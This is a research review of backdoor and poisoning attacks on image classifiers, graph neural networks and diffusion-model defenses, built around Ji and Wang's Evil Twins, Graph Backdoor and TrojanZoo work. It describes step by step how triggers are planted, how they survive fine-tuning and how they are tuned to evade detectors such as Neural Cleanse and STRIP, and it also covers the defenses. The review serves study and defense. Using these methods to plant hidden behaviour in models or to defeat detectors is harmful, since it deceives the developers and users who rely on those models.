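# Shouling Ji and Ting Wang's joint research on neural network backdoors: Evil Twins, Graph Backdoor and TrojanZoo

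## Backdoors in neural networks, and the joint work before 2020

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that someone plants in a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. For example, a face recognition system with a backdoor might identify people correctly unless they wear a specific pair of glasses, in which case it identifies them as an administrator. A user who tests the system only on ordinary photographs would not notice the backdoor.

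Shouling Ji's group at Zhejiang University in China and Ting Wang's group, then at Pennsylvania State University, wrote three papers that are often cited in research on backdoors. Wang is now an associate professor at Stony Brook University in New York State, where he leads the ALPS Lab, which works on machine learning, privacy and security. The earliest paper, *A Tale of Evil Twins*, by Pang, Shen and colleagues (2019), is about attacks that alter the input and the model together. It went online in November 2019 and was presented at the ACM CCS security conference in 2020. *Graph Backdoor*, by Xi, Pang, Ji and Wang, is about networks that process graphs. It went online in June 2020 and was published at USENIX Security in 2021. *TrojanZoo*, by Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), compares attacks and defenses on one software platform. It went online in December 2020 and appeared at IEEE Euro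 S&P in 2022. The first authors, Ren Pang and Zhaohan Xi, were Wang's students.

Ji and Wang worked together before these three papers. The *Selected Publication* list kept by Ji's group at Zhejiang University includes joint papers with Wang from 2018 on, some of them on anonymity in graph data and on image CAPTCHAs. DEEPSEC, from 2019, is a platform for testing adversarial inputs and the defenses against them. The earlier joint paper most relevant to backdoors is from 2018, and understanding it requires some background.

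### Three ways to make a classifier fail

A traffic-sign classifier might sort photographs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. Training adjusts its parameters θ to lower a loss ℓ, a number that measures how far the model's answer for an input x is from the correct one. An attacker who wants the model to classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign can use the same loss, replace the correct answer with the wrong answer t, and lower ℓ(x, t; θ). *A Tale of Evil Twins* describes the possible attacks in this form, and they differ in what the attacker changes.

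To create an adversarial input, the attacker changes x and leaves θ alone. For example, the attacker takes a photograph of a stop sign, calculates how the loss responds to each pixel, and adjusts the pixels, each by at most a small limit ε, until the model classifies the photograph differently. The adjustments are tailored to that photograph and generally don't work on others.

To poison a model, an attacker leaves the input x unchanged and alters the model's parameters θ, either directly or by tampering with the training data. The model then misclassifies one or more unaltered photographs that the attacker has chosen. Its predictions on other photographs have to stay close to what they were, or the developer will notice.

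A backdoor changes both the input and the model's parameters θ. The attacker picks a pattern r, such as a yellow sticker, and a wrong answer t, called the target class. The attacker then adjusts θ to lower the average of ℓ(x + r, t; θ) over many photographs x while keeping the answers correct on photographs without the pattern. Afterwards, the model classifies a stop sign with the sticker as a speed limit sign, even in a photograph the attacker has never seen.

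Two numbers measure how well a backdoor works. If a tester puts the sticker on 200 stop signs and the model assigns 184 of them to the target class, the attack success rate is 92%. If a model without the backdoor classifies 950 of 1,000 ordinary photographs correctly and the backdoored model classifies 940 correctly, the clean accuracy drop is one percentage point. The developer can look for an accuracy drop by comparing models or checking against a required accuracy, but nobody can measure the attack success rate without knowing the trigger.

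### BadNets and TrojanNN

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) carried out the traffic sign attack in *BadNets*. They copied photographs from a set of U.S. road images, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto the stop signs, relabeled the signs as speed-limit signs and trained an ordinary sign detector on the enlarged set. The attacker chooses the trigger in advance, and training ties it to the target class. The resulting model classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its accuracy on clean photographs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a model without the backdoor. A small picture of a bomb worked better as a trigger, at 94.2%, but lowered clean accuracy by 2.9 points. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and the model labeled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. They tested only one such photograph, but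 it shows that a physical trigger can work when photographed.

BadNets assumes that the attacker runs the training. The attack in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2018), which later papers call TrojanNN, instead starts from a trained model and needs none of its training data. The attacker chooses the trigger's position and shape, such as the outline of the Apple logo, and picks a neuron inside the network that responds easily to pixels in that region. An optimizer then adjusts the colors inside the outline until the neuron activates strongly; in the paper's illustration, its value rises from 0.1 to 10. Next, the attacker creates a stand-in training image for each class by adjusting the pixels of an average face until the model confidently assigns it to that class. Finally, the attacker retrains the later layers on the stand-in images with their own labels and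 on copies with the trigger added, labeled as the target class.

On average, TrojanNN raised error on the original data by 2.35 percentage points, and the models assigned 96.58% of stamped images to the target. Liu and colleagues report that an arbitrary logo with untuned colors hardly works in this setting. Such a logo slightly activates many neurons, so retraining has to increase many weights, which degrades the model's normal behavior. BadNets can use an arbitrary sticker because its attacker has the real training data. Still, TrojanNN only partly optimizes its trigger. The attacker chooses the shape by hand and fixes the colors before retraining the model, so the trigger is never adjusted to the retrained model.

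### Four defenses

*Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), inspects a model before anyone uses it. (The first author is Bolun Wang, not Ting Wang.) The idea is that a backdoor creates a shortcut. In an honest sign classifier, turning every photograph into a speed-limit sign should take a large overlay; in a backdoored one, a patch the size of the sticker is enough. So the defender takes each class in turn and searches for the smallest overlay that sends clean images from all other classes into it. The search minimizes

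ℓ(f(x with overlay), class) + λ · (size of the overlay),

where f is the model and λ sets how heavily size counts. The defender then looks for a class whose overlay is abnormally small. The anomaly index is the overlay's distance from the median size, divided by the typical distance (the median absolute deviation, scaled by a constant), and an index above 2 marks the class as suspect.

All six backdoored models in the tests scored above 3, and their clean counterparts scored below 2. The method was less precise at identifying which class was backdoored. In a face model with 1,283 identities, it flagged the correct one along with 23 that were not backdoored. On two TrojanNN models, it found overlays that set off the backdoor but were less than a fifth the size of the real trigger and in a different place. The method depends on the trigger being small and working on inputs of every class.

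*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) instead examines inputs while the model is running. It blends each incoming image with several random clean images and records the model's predictions for the blends. Predictions vary when a clean stop sign is blended with other signs, but they stay the same if the stop sign has the trigger sticker, because the sticker overrides the rest of the picture. In the paper's example with handwritten digits, the model had learned to label anything with a small square in the corner as 7. A plain 8 blended with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7 produced varying predictions, while the same 8 with the square produced 7 every time. The defender measures this variation as entropy and rejects inputs whose entropy is below a threshold. With the threshold set to reject 1% of clean inputs, fewer than 1% of inputs with a trigger got through overall.

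Fine-pruning repairs a model without first checking whether it has a backdoor. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) builds on the observation in *BadNets* that some neurons stay dormant on clean inputs and activate only for the trigger. The defender runs clean data through the network, ranks the neurons in a late layer by average activity, and removes them, least active first, until accuracy on clean data begins to fall. When accuracy was allowed to drop by about four points, pruning alone cut the attack success rate from 99% to 0% on a face model, from 77% to 13% on a speech model and from 98% to 35% on a traffic sign model. An attacker who expects pruning can train the backdoor into the same neurons that handle clean inputs, so the full defense also briefly retrains the model on clean data. In the best case, it reduced the success rate to 0% while lowering accuracy by 0.4 points.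 Bolun Wang and colleagues found that fine-pruning rapidly lowered accuracy on their own traffic sign model.

Adversarial training comes from research on adversarial inputs. The defender repeatedly crafts altered inputs that fool the current model and trains it on them with their correct labels, so that small alterations no longer fool it. *TrojanZoo* includes it among the methods for cleaning a suspect model. The reasoning is that a small trigger also alters the input, so a model trained to give the same answer when an image changes slightly may also be unaffected by the trigger.

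### Pre-trained models as the way in

Few developers train a large network from scratch. Most download one that someone else has trained on a large general dataset, keep the part that turns an image into a list of numerical features (the feature extractor, f), attach a small classifier g, and fine-tune the combination g(f(x)) on their own data. Ji and Wang's backdoor papers share this setting. The attacker publishes a tampered f, waits for someone to build a system on it, and submits inputs that contain the trigger once the system is in use. However, the developer's fine-tuning changes the parameters and may remove the backdoor.

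*BadNets* had described and tested this scenario in 2017. Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of their backdoored U.S. model to recognize Swedish signs. Accuracy was 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, so the backdoor survived in weakened form. When they multiplied the weights feeding the trigger-sensitive neurons by 20 before releasing the model, accuracy on signs with the trigger fell to 45.1%, about 25 points below a model without the backdoor on the same images. Accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 68.3%, compared with 72.7% for the model without the backdoor. The attack made the Swedish model less accurate, but the attacker could not choose which wrong answer it gave.

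Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2018) addressed that lack of control in *Model-Reuse Attacks on Deep Learning Systems*. The first author is Yujie Ji of Lehigh University, where Wang then worked; Shouling Ji is a co-author. An earlier paper from Wang's group, *Backdoor Attacks against Learning Systems* (2017), had considered a similar setting but assumed the attacker had the training data for both the original and the new task. In the 2018 paper, the attacker does not know the developer's classifier, fine-tuning method or data. To show that this setting was realistic, Yujie Ji and colleagues searched 16,167 machine learning projects active on GitHub in 2016 and found that 2,220 (13.7%) used at least one of five popular pre-trained networks.

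The attack aims at one input chosen in advance, such as a particular patient's skin photograph, and one example of the class it should land in. The paper calls the chosen input a "trigger", but no pattern carries over to other images, so in the vocabulary used here the result is a poisoned model and not a backdoor. The attacker builds it in a loop:

1. Make noisy copies of both images, leaving intact the regions that matter most for their classification.
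2. Find each image's salient features, those that stay large and steady across its copies. The score for a feature is its mean divided by its standard deviation.
3. For every parameter in one layer, estimate how far changing it would move the chosen input's features toward those of the example, and how much it would disturb the example itself. The second estimate stands in for damage to other inputs, since the attacker has no other data.
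4. Change only parameters that score very high on the first count and very low on the second, then return to step 2 until the features settle.

Ji and colleagues ran this against four systems, with 100 chosen inputs in each set of experiments. Three were classifiers:

| System | Data for the new task | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy drop, new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer screening | 3,239 images, 3 diagnoses | 98% | 0.3 points |
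| Speech recognition | 4,684 spoken digits | 96% | 0.6 points |
| Face verification | 25,000 images, 500 people | 97% | 0.3 points |

The fourth predicted a car's steering angle from three cameras. Tampering with the network behind the center camera raised the squared error on the chosen scenes to 0.22, compared with the untampered system's average of 0.018.

With 100 trials per setting, differences of a point or two between the success rates mean little. The resistance to fine-tuning is the stronger result. On the skin cancer system, the success rate leveled off at around 96% after 400 passes through the developer's data. Replacing the developer's classifier with three other designs gave success rates of 99%, 94% and 80%, and 73% of the tampered models worked with every design. In the speech system, altering the middle layers worked best, because fine-tuning easily erased changes close to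 the output, while changes close to the input had to be large and damaged accuracy. Adding random noise to the parameters was a poor remedy, since enough noise to bring the success rate down to 88% also lowered accuracy by 7.5 points.

Ji and colleagues attributed the attack's success to the capacity of large networks, which can memorize one unusual case without disturbing the rest. They tested this by shrinking the face network. The full network was 28% more vulnerable than one with half its filters removed, but it was also 13.3% more accurate, so the comparison doesn't show whether the added vulnerability came from spare capacity or from better overall performance.

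The paper described its rules for choosing parameters as heuristic and named a proper optimization framework as the next step. A year later, *A Tale of Evil Twins* proposed such a framework, in which the attacker could also optimize the input.

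## 2020: A Tale of Evil Twins, on attacks that change both the input and the model

In *A Tale of Evil Twins*, Pang and colleagues asked whether an attacker is better off changing both the input and the model a little than changing one of them a lot. Their method, input-model co-optimization (IMC), optimizes the two changes together.

### One objective for several attacks

Pang and colleagues judge an attack by its efficacy, fidelity and specificity. Efficacy is the model's confidence in the wrong answer. Fidelity is how closely the altered photograph resembles the original, and the fidelity loss is the largest change to any pixel. Specificity is how little the attack affects the model's classification of other photographs, and the specificity loss is the share of them that the model now classifies differently. An attack can be perfect on two of these measures but not all three, because the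 model's answer stays the same if neither the photograph nor the model changes. An attacker who changes only the model, for instance, keeps perfect fidelity but loses specificity.

Let T be the set of inputs the attacker cares about, x₀ one of those inputs before any change, and θ₀ the original model. The attacker solves

min over θ of the average over x₀ in T of [ min over x of ℓ(x, t; θ) ],

where x must stay within a distance ε of x₀, and the answers of θ on other inputs may differ from those of θ₀ by at most δ on average.

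Familiar attacks are special cases of this formulation. Setting δ = 0 with a single input in T gives an adversarial input, and setting ε = 0 gives a poisoned model. A backdoor attack applies the same change and the same target class to every input in T.

Hard limits are awkward to optimize under, so Pang and colleagues turn them into penalties and minimize

ℓ(x, t; θ) + λ · (fidelity loss of x) + ν · (specificity loss of θ).

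A high λ pushes the attacker toward changing the model, and a high ν toward changing the input. The best input depends on the model and the best model depends on the input, so IMC alternates between them:

1. Hold the model fixed and adjust the pixels in small steps that lower the loss, staying within ε of the original.
2. Hold the input fixed and retrain the model on the original training data mixed with copies of the altered input, labeled as the target class.
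3. Return to step 1 with the new model, until neither changes much.

The procedure usually took fewer than 20 rounds. Pang and colleagues prove that the update in step 2 lowers the joint objective if step 1 has found the best input for the current model. In a deep network, step 1 finds only a good input, so the proof makes the procedure plausible but doesn't guarantee the best attack.

### Leverage and amplification

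The main experiments used four image datasets. On each, Pang and colleagues attacked 1,000 randomly chosen test images, each with a random wrong class as its target, and measured specificity on the remaining test images. The last column below gives the average loss of specificity from attacking a single image through the model alone, at 90% confidence in the wrong class.

| Dataset | Content | Accuracy before the attack | Clean accuracy drop, model change only |
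|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | Small photographs, 10 classes | 95.23% | 0.12 points |
| ImageNet subset | Larger photographs, 20 classes | 94.56% | 3.83 points |
| ISIC | Skin lesions, 7 diagnoses | 88.18% | 1.62 points |
| GTSRB | Traffic signs, 43 classes | 99.12% | 0.27 points |

The results are in relative units. A fidelity loss of 1 is the pixel change an attacker needs when altering only the input, and a specificity loss of 1 is the damage to other inputs when the attacker alters only the model.

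Pang and colleagues describe a leverage effect, in which a small increase in one loss produces a much larger reduction in the other. On GTSRB, with confidence held at 0.9, raising the fidelity loss from 0 to 0.05 cut the specificity loss by more than 0.48, so 5% of the usual pixel change removed about half of the damage to other inputs. The effect also works in the other direction. On CIFAR10, accepting a specificity loss of 0.1 reduced the required pixel change by 37%.

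Some of these savings are tiny in absolute terms. Halving the damage on GTSRB saves about 0.13 percentage points of accuracy, which a developer would probably not notice. The effect matters more on the ImageNet subset, where there are almost four points to save.

The amplification effect concerns the model's confidence in the wrong diagnosis. On ISIC, changing only the input, at a fidelity loss of 0.2, gave a confidence of about 0.25. Changing only the model, at a specificity loss of 0.2, gave about 0.4. Making both changes, each at the same loss as before, gave more than 0.8, which is more than the sum of the separate results.

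The sum of the separate effects is a questionable baseline, however. Classifiers convert scores into probabilities between 0 and 1, so two effects that simply add in the scores can raise the probability by more than the sum of their separate increases. If the model initially gave the wrong diagnosis a probability of 5%, adding the two effects on the log-odds scale would bring it to about 81%, with no special interaction between them. Stronger evidence is that the joint attack reached a confidence of 1 on all four datasets, while neither separate attack exceeded 0.9 even with its full budget.

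### The spherical-cap argument

Pang and colleagues explain the leverage effect with geometry. Each image is a point in a space with d dimensions, one for each pixel value, and the classifier is a boundary that separates stop signs from speed-limit signs. The stop sign under attack lies at a distance h from the boundary. Creating an adversarial input means moving the image across that distance. Poisoning the model leaves the image where it is and makes the boundary bulge out far enough to enclose it. Any other image inside the bulge changes class too.

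The argument treats the bulge as a spherical cap, the piece that a flat cut slices off a ball. The ball's radius r stands for how sharply the model can bend its boundary. If the attacker moves the input a fraction z of the way, the cap only needs a height of (1 − z)h. A shorter cap is also narrower in every other dimension, so its volume shrinks much faster than its height. The share of the specificity loss that remains is V((1 − z)h) / V(h), where

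V(a) = ∫ sinᵈ(s) ds, from s = 0 to s = arccos(1 − a/r).

When the cap is small compared with the ball, this share is roughly (1 − z)^((d+1)/2). For d = 50 and z = 10%, it is 0.9^25.5, or about 0.07, so a tenth of the pixel change removes about 93% of the damage. If the cap is as large as half the ball, the exact formula gives a reduction of about 52%. Pang and colleagues prove that in this model the fraction of damage removed exceeds z for any z between 0 and 1.

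The proof is about caps, though, and it makes strong assumptions. It assumes that the boundary is flat before the attack and spherical after it, and that images are spread evenly through the cap. Real photographs are spread very unevenly, since most combinations of pixel values look like noise.

The paper's measurements also fit the formula poorly. A CIFAR10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and with d that large, even a 5% change to the input should remove practically all of the damage. The measured reduction in damage on GTSRB would fit a space of about 25 dimensions, and the CIFAR10 figures would fit about 4. Perhaps photographs vary in only a few directions that matter. But a small bulge around one photograph should contain hardly any others, and on the ImageNet subset the attack on one image lowered accuracy by 3.83 points. Retraining must therefore move the boundary in other places too.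 The argument is a good reason to expect a lopsided trade-off, but not a way to predict how lopsided it will be.

### Better backdoors, and the defenses against them

Pang and colleagues applied IMC to backdoors by modifying TrojanNN, which fixes its trigger before retraining the model. Their version keeps updating the trigger as the model changes, and it can also optimize the trigger's size or transparency. For a fair comparison, both attacks used the original training data. The paper highlights results from two individual settings. On GTSRB, with a trigger 40% as wide as the image and 70% transparent, the new version's attack success rate was 39 percentage points higher than TrojanNN's. On CIFAR10, with a trigger 30% as wide as the image and 20% transparent, it was 36 points higher.

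The optimized backdoors were also harder to detect. On GTSRB, their anomaly index under Neural Cleanse was more than 2 lower than TrojanNN's, and the detection threshold is 2. STRIP's F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls with missed triggers and false alarms, was more than 0.3 lower. A third detector, ABS, caught nearly all the TrojanNN models on CIFAR10 but only about 40% of the optimized ones with large triggers. All of these were adaptive attacks, in which the attacker added the detector's measure to the loss, so the figures don't show how much co-optimization achieves by itself.

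Pang and colleagues combined Neural Cleanse and STRIP into one detector. It beat STRIP alone by less than 0.2 against the optimized backdoors and did worse than STRIP alone against plain TrojanNN.

The attacks on single images were not adapted to any detector, and their results against detection were more mixed. On the ImageNet subset, increasing the fidelity loss from 0 to 0.35 lowered the detection rate of a method that inspects the model from 0.63 to 0.44, but raised the rates of two methods that inspect inputs from about 0.17 to around 0.5. The attacker could choose which kind of detector to be more exposed to, but a defender running both kinds would still catch many of the attacks.

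Adversarial training was the most surprising failure. Pang and colleagues retrained the poisoned models on adversarial inputs, which made them much more resistant to ordinary adversarial attacks. On ISIC, those attacks then succeeded less than 40% of the time, while the joint attack still succeeded close to 80% of the time with a far smaller pixel change. The paper describes the difference in pixel change as two orders of magnitude, but the limits it lists are 0.03 for ordinary attacks and 0.001 for the joint attack, a factor of 30. The factor was 15 on CIFAR10 and 4 on the ImageNet subset, and the limits were equal on GTSRB. *TrojanZoo* later reported a conflicting result on this defense.

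### Does resisting one attack help against the other?

IMC is about an attacker who changes both the input and the model. Much of the later research is about defense, specifically whether a model that withstands adversarial inputs is also safer from backdoors.

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, found the opposite. They added a small trigger to 5% of the training images, all from the target class, so every label remained correct. On CIFAR10 test images with the trigger, the backdoor worked 64.1% of the time after ordinary training and 99.9% after adversarial training. On ImageNet, the rates were 3.9% and 65.4%. Their explanation is that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore faint patterns and rely on robust ones, and a trigger that always appears with the same class is a very robust pattern.

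This supports the view that the two weaknesses interact and that a defense against one can strengthen an attack through the other. But the paper's NeurIPS meta-reviewer doubted that "trade-off" was the right word, and thought that robust models use different features and so more readily pick up triggers that agree with the labels. Later results fit this narrower claim better. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021), a backdoor attack succeeded every time after ordinary training but at most 5% of the time after adversarial training. The training errors suggest that this was because the adversarially trained model largely failed to fit the poisoned examples.

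The kind of adversarial training also matters. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (2022), by Gao, Wu and colleagues, tested many combinations of triggers and perturbations. Larger perturbations did not make the model more vulnerable to backdoors when the training used spatial changes to the image instead of limited changes to pixel values.

Weng and colleagues also found that adversarial training had an advantage for the defender. Repairing an ordinary CIFAR10 model with Neural Cleanse reduced the success rate of a complex watermark trigger from 99.7% to 39.3%, while repairing an adversarially trained model reduced it from 92.7% to 1.2%. Adversarial training may not account for the whole difference, because the poisoned images had false labels in the ordinary model and correct labels in the adversarially trained one.

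### Do adversarial inputs and triggers use the same features?

Other researchers have looked inside the network for the connection between adversarial inputs and backdoors. *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2024), by Niu and colleagues, bases a defense on the observation that a backdoored model tends to assign adversarial inputs crafted against it to the backdoor's target class, even when the attacker doesn't aim for that class. *Shared Adversarial Unlearning*, a 2023 defense by Wei and colleagues, also crafts adversarial inputs and weakens the backdoor by training the model to stop responding to them.

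Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) found in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* that this effect depends on the dataset and the trigger, which makes it weaker evidence for a common mechanism behind the two attacks than if it held everywhere. They studied vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process the patches together, while the earlier studies had used convolutional networks. On CIFAR10 the results resembled Niu's. On CIFAR100, which has 100 classes, fewer than 1% of adversarial inputs ended up in the target class when the trigger was a TrojanNN patch or a blended image, which is no more than chance. The rates were higher for some subtle triggers that spread over the whole image.

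Adversarial changes can cancel a backdoor even in models where they rarely activate one. Karayalçin and colleagues started from images that already had the trigger and searched for small changes that would alter the model's prediction. This returned 20% to 50% of the images to their original class. Inside the network, the changes pushed against the direction that represents the trigger.

Adversarial training can produce something like a backdoor without an attacker. Fast adversarial training generates each altered image in a single step to save time, but it sometimes collapses. In one CIFAR10 run, the final model correctly classified 77% of single-step adversarial inputs and none of the multi-step ones. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, argue that the model has learned to classify images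 by a pattern in the single-step changes, as it would with a weak trigger. As evidence, they show that fine-tuning the collapsed model on clean images, a standard backdoor repair, raised its accuracy on multi-step inputs to about 34%, though the collapse tended to return as training continued.

These studies make a common mechanism more plausible, at least for some triggers. They don't test the central claim of *A Tale of Evil Twins*, that optimizing changes to the input and the model together helps an attacker more than making them separately.

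Some research on provable defenses now assumes a joint attack. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) defines robustness to backdoors as a guarantee that small changes to the training data and the test input together cannot change the prediction. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) assumes the attacker can alter a limited number of training images, and the test image by the same distance. Its experiments use handwritten digits and CIFAR10, so such guarantees are still far from covering large models.

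### Poisoning the defense itself

Ji, Wang and Pang returned to the combination of adversarial inputs and poisoned models in *Watch the Watchers! On the Security Risks of Robustness-Enhancing Diffusion Models* (2025), with Changjiang Li as first author. An earlier version went online in June 2024. The attack targets diffusion models, which are networks that learn to remove noise from images. To clean an image before classification, defenders add noise, which drowns out any adversarial change, and then use a diffusion model to remove the noise. Many defenders would download the diffusion model, as they would other large networks.

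Li and colleagues state a joint objective over the trigger and the diffusion model, much like IMC's, but in practice they optimize the two in sequence rather than alternating between them. They first optimize the trigger as an adversarial change, a single faint pattern that fools a stand-in classifier on many images. They then train the diffusion model to preserve that pattern while still cleaning everything else.

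On CIFAR10, the classifier misclassified 11.6% of images with the trigger when used with an unpoisoned diffusion model, and 81.7% when used with the poisoned one. Poisoning lowered accuracy on clean images by only 0.2 points and on ordinary adversarial inputs from 86.3% to 84.5%, so a defender who tested the download would see little wrong. The trigger does little without the poisoned model, which supports the broader idea of mutual reinforcement. But because the procedure has two stages, the result is not evidence that alternating between optimizing the trigger and the model helps.

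The attack also has limits. When the classifier was a vision transformer, the attacker could steer only 10.4% of CIFAR10 images to a chosen class, about the rate of random guessing, but 41.6% of ImageNet images. Adversarial training of the classifier, which had failed against IMC in 2020, held the success rate for a chosen class to 10% on a standard convolutional network. An attacker who prepared for this defense raised the rate to 28%.

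The cleaning method may also offer less protection than these experiments assume. *DiffBreak* (NeurIPS 2025) reports that attacks that use correct gradients can defeat an untampered diffusion model, and that the defense fails if the attacker can submit the same image repeatedly.

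## 2021: Graph Backdoor, on networks that classify graphs

The attacks in *A Tale of Evil Twins* work on images. In *Graph Backdoor*, Xi, Pang and colleagues (2021) planted backdoors in neural networks that process graphs, which consist of nodes and the edges between them. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds. In a payment network, the nodes are accounts and the edges are transfers.

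### How a graph neural network works

A graph neural network (GNN) starts with a list of numbers, or features, for each node. For an atom, the features might encode the element and the charge. Each layer combines a node's features with those of its neighbors, for instance by averaging them, and then applies a learned transformation:

new h(v) = transform( aggregate of h(u), where u is v or a neighbor of v ).

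After one layer, an atom's representation h(v) reflects the atoms bonded to it. After two, it also reflects the atoms two bonds away. A classifier can use these representations to label single nodes, for instance to flag fraudulent accounts. The network can also pool them into one representation and label the whole graph, for example as a toxic molecule.

An attacker can put the same patch of pixels in the bottom right corner of every photograph, but graphs have no corners, their nodes have no fixed order, and they differ in size. An attacker targeting a graph classifier therefore has to decide how the trigger's nodes connect, what features they have and which part of each graph they occupy.

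### The attack step by step

Xi and colleagues call their method the Graph Trojaning Attack, or GTA. As in the model-reuse attacks of 2018, the attacker publishes a pre-trained network without knowing which classifier a developer will add to it. The attacker chooses a target class and a trigger size, such as three nodes, and has a small sample of data for the developer's task. For a molecule from another class, the attack works like this:

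1. Search the molecule for a subgraph that has as many nodes as the trigger and resembles it.
2. Feed that subgraph to a generator, a small neural network that encodes each node as a vector and computes the trigger's edges and features from the encodings.
3. Replace the subgraph with the trigger. Because the two are similar, the molecule changes little.
4. Update the GNN and the generator in turn, so that the trigger works better and the GNN still behaves normally without it.

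In step 2, the generator joins two nodes if the cosine similarity of their encodings is at least 0.5. This similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose the three nodes have the encodings (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1). The first and second have a similarity of about 0.71, as do the second and third, so the generator joins both pairs. The first and third have a similarity of 0, so the generator doesn't join them, and the trigger is a chain. If the encodings in another molecule are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 0.5), all the similarities exceed 0.5 and the trigger is a triangle.

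Step 4 lowers two losses. Let f be the tampered GNN, f₀ the original, m(G; g) the graph G with the trigger g in place, and Δ the distance between two representations. The attack loss is

ℓ_atk = average of Δ( f(m(G; g)), f(G′) ),

where G comes from another class and G′ from the target class. Lowering it moves graphs with the trigger close to ordinary graphs of the target class. The retention loss is

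ℓ_ret = average of Δ( f(G), f₀(G) )

over graphs without the trigger. Lowering it keeps their representations where they were.

Neither loss involves the developer's classifier. If a toxic molecule with the trigger has almost the same representation as harmless molecules, a classifier of any design that labels the harmless ones correctly will probably label the toxic one as harmless too.

### Experiments and limits

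Xi and colleagues tested GTA on seven datasets with three types of GNN. By default, the attacker had 1% of the data for the developer's task.

| Dataset | What the model classifies | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| AIDS | Whole graphs (molecules) | 98.0% |
| Toxicant | Whole graphs (molecules) | 99.8% |
| Android apps | Whole graphs (which parts of the code call which) | 94.3% to 96.2% |
| Bitcoin | Nodes (transactions) | 89.7% |
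| Facebook | Nodes (pages) | 69.1% |

The attack was less reliable on single nodes, especially on Facebook. The baselines were simplified versions of GTA that used one trigger for all graphs. One used a subgraph with every possible edge as the trigger, and the other optimized the edges. The comparison is a good way to measure the benefit of fitting the trigger to each graph, but it doesn't show how GTA compares with other researchers' attacks.

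Fitting the trigger to each graph also defeated a version of Neural Cleanse that Xi and colleagues adapted to graphs. Under GTA, a change that moves one molecule to the target class may not work for the next, so Neural Cleanse finds no unusually small change that works for all of them.

Xi and colleagues acknowledge that GTA can produce graphs that don't correspond to anything real. For example, replacing a few atoms may give a molecule that cannot exist. That doesn't matter if the attacker only has to upload a data file, but it would be an obstacle if someone had to synthesize the molecule before the model classified it.

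### Which attack came first

The first version of *Graph Backdoor* (2020), dated June 21, 2020, introduces GTA as "the first class of backdoor attacks against GNNs". That same month, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2020) made the same claim in *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* for an attack developed at Duke University. The Duke paper appeared at the SACMAT conference in June 2021, two months before *Graph Backdoor* did at USENIX Security. The dates are so close that neither group is likely to have built on the other's work, and GTA has no clear claim to be the first.

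The two attacks work differently, though. The Duke attacker generates one random subgraph and uses it as the trigger in every graph. To insert it, the attacker rewires randomly chosen nodes to match the trigger. The attacker does this to some of the training graphs and relabels them as the target class, but doesn't alter the model itself. One experiment used graphs of 1,481 Twitter users and the accounts connected to them. A trigger of about 19 nodes, or 30% of the average graph, succeeded on 90% of the test graphs and lowered clean accuracy by three percentage points. GTA added triggers that vary from graph to graph, an attack through a pre-trained model, and attacks on single nodes.

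Zaixi Zhang and colleagues also tested a defense that classifies many random samples of a graph's connections and takes a majority vote. On the Twitter data, it reduced the attack success rate by 39 percentage points when the trigger was 20% of the size of the average graph, but by less than one point when the trigger was 30%.

They found that random subgraphs worked better as triggers than subgraphs designed to resemble natural networks. They attributed this to a GNN more easily associating an unusual pattern with the target class. But an unusual pattern should also be easier for a defender to find, and this became the main criticism of GTA.

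### GTA's triggers stand out

Suhang Wang's group, also at Pennsylvania State University, did much of the later testing of GTA. In these tests, the attacker poisons the training graph, and the developer then trains a model on it to classify nodes. This is closer to the Duke setting than to the one Xi and colleagues designed GTA for.

Dai, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, first looked at how many nodes GTA has to poison. On OGB-arxiv, a citation network of 169,343 papers, the attack success rate was 37.4% with 80 poisoned nodes and 94.8% with 2,400. GTA chooses these nodes at random, so many of them may be near-duplicates.

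Dai and colleagues then tried a simple defense, removing the 10% of edges that joined the least similar nodes. Papers tend to cite papers on similar subjects, so neighbors in a citation network usually have similar features, but GTA's losses don't require the trigger's nodes to resemble their neighbors. The defense cut GTA's success rate from 94.8% to 1.4%, while clean accuracy fell by only about one point. On PubMed, a smaller citation network, GTA still had a success rate of 28.1% after the same defense.

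Their own attack, UGBA, penalizes the trigger generator when a trigger edge joins dissimilar nodes. It also groups the nodes by their representations and poisons typical members of each group. With 160 poisoned nodes on OGB-arxiv, it still succeeded 93.1% of the time after the defender had removed edges between dissimilar nodes.

UGBA's triggers still had unusual features. Cosine similarity ignores the lengths of feature vectors, so a trigger node can resemble its neighbors by this measure and still have abnormally large features. *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks* (Zhang and Dai, 2024) exploited this with an autoencoder, a network that compresses data and then tries to reconstruct it, which works well for typical nodes and badly for outliers. Removing the 3% of nodes with the largest reconstruction errors reduced the success rates of GTA and UGBA on PubMed from 86.6% and 92.3%, respectively,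 to 0%. A variant of the Duke attack stayed at about 32%, because it draws its trigger features from a distribution that matches that of the real nodes.

Zhang and Dai argue that models memorize outliers easily, so a trigger generator trained only to maximize attack success will tend to produce outliers. Their attack, DPGBA, trains the generator against an outlier detector, which makes the triggers look more like normal data.

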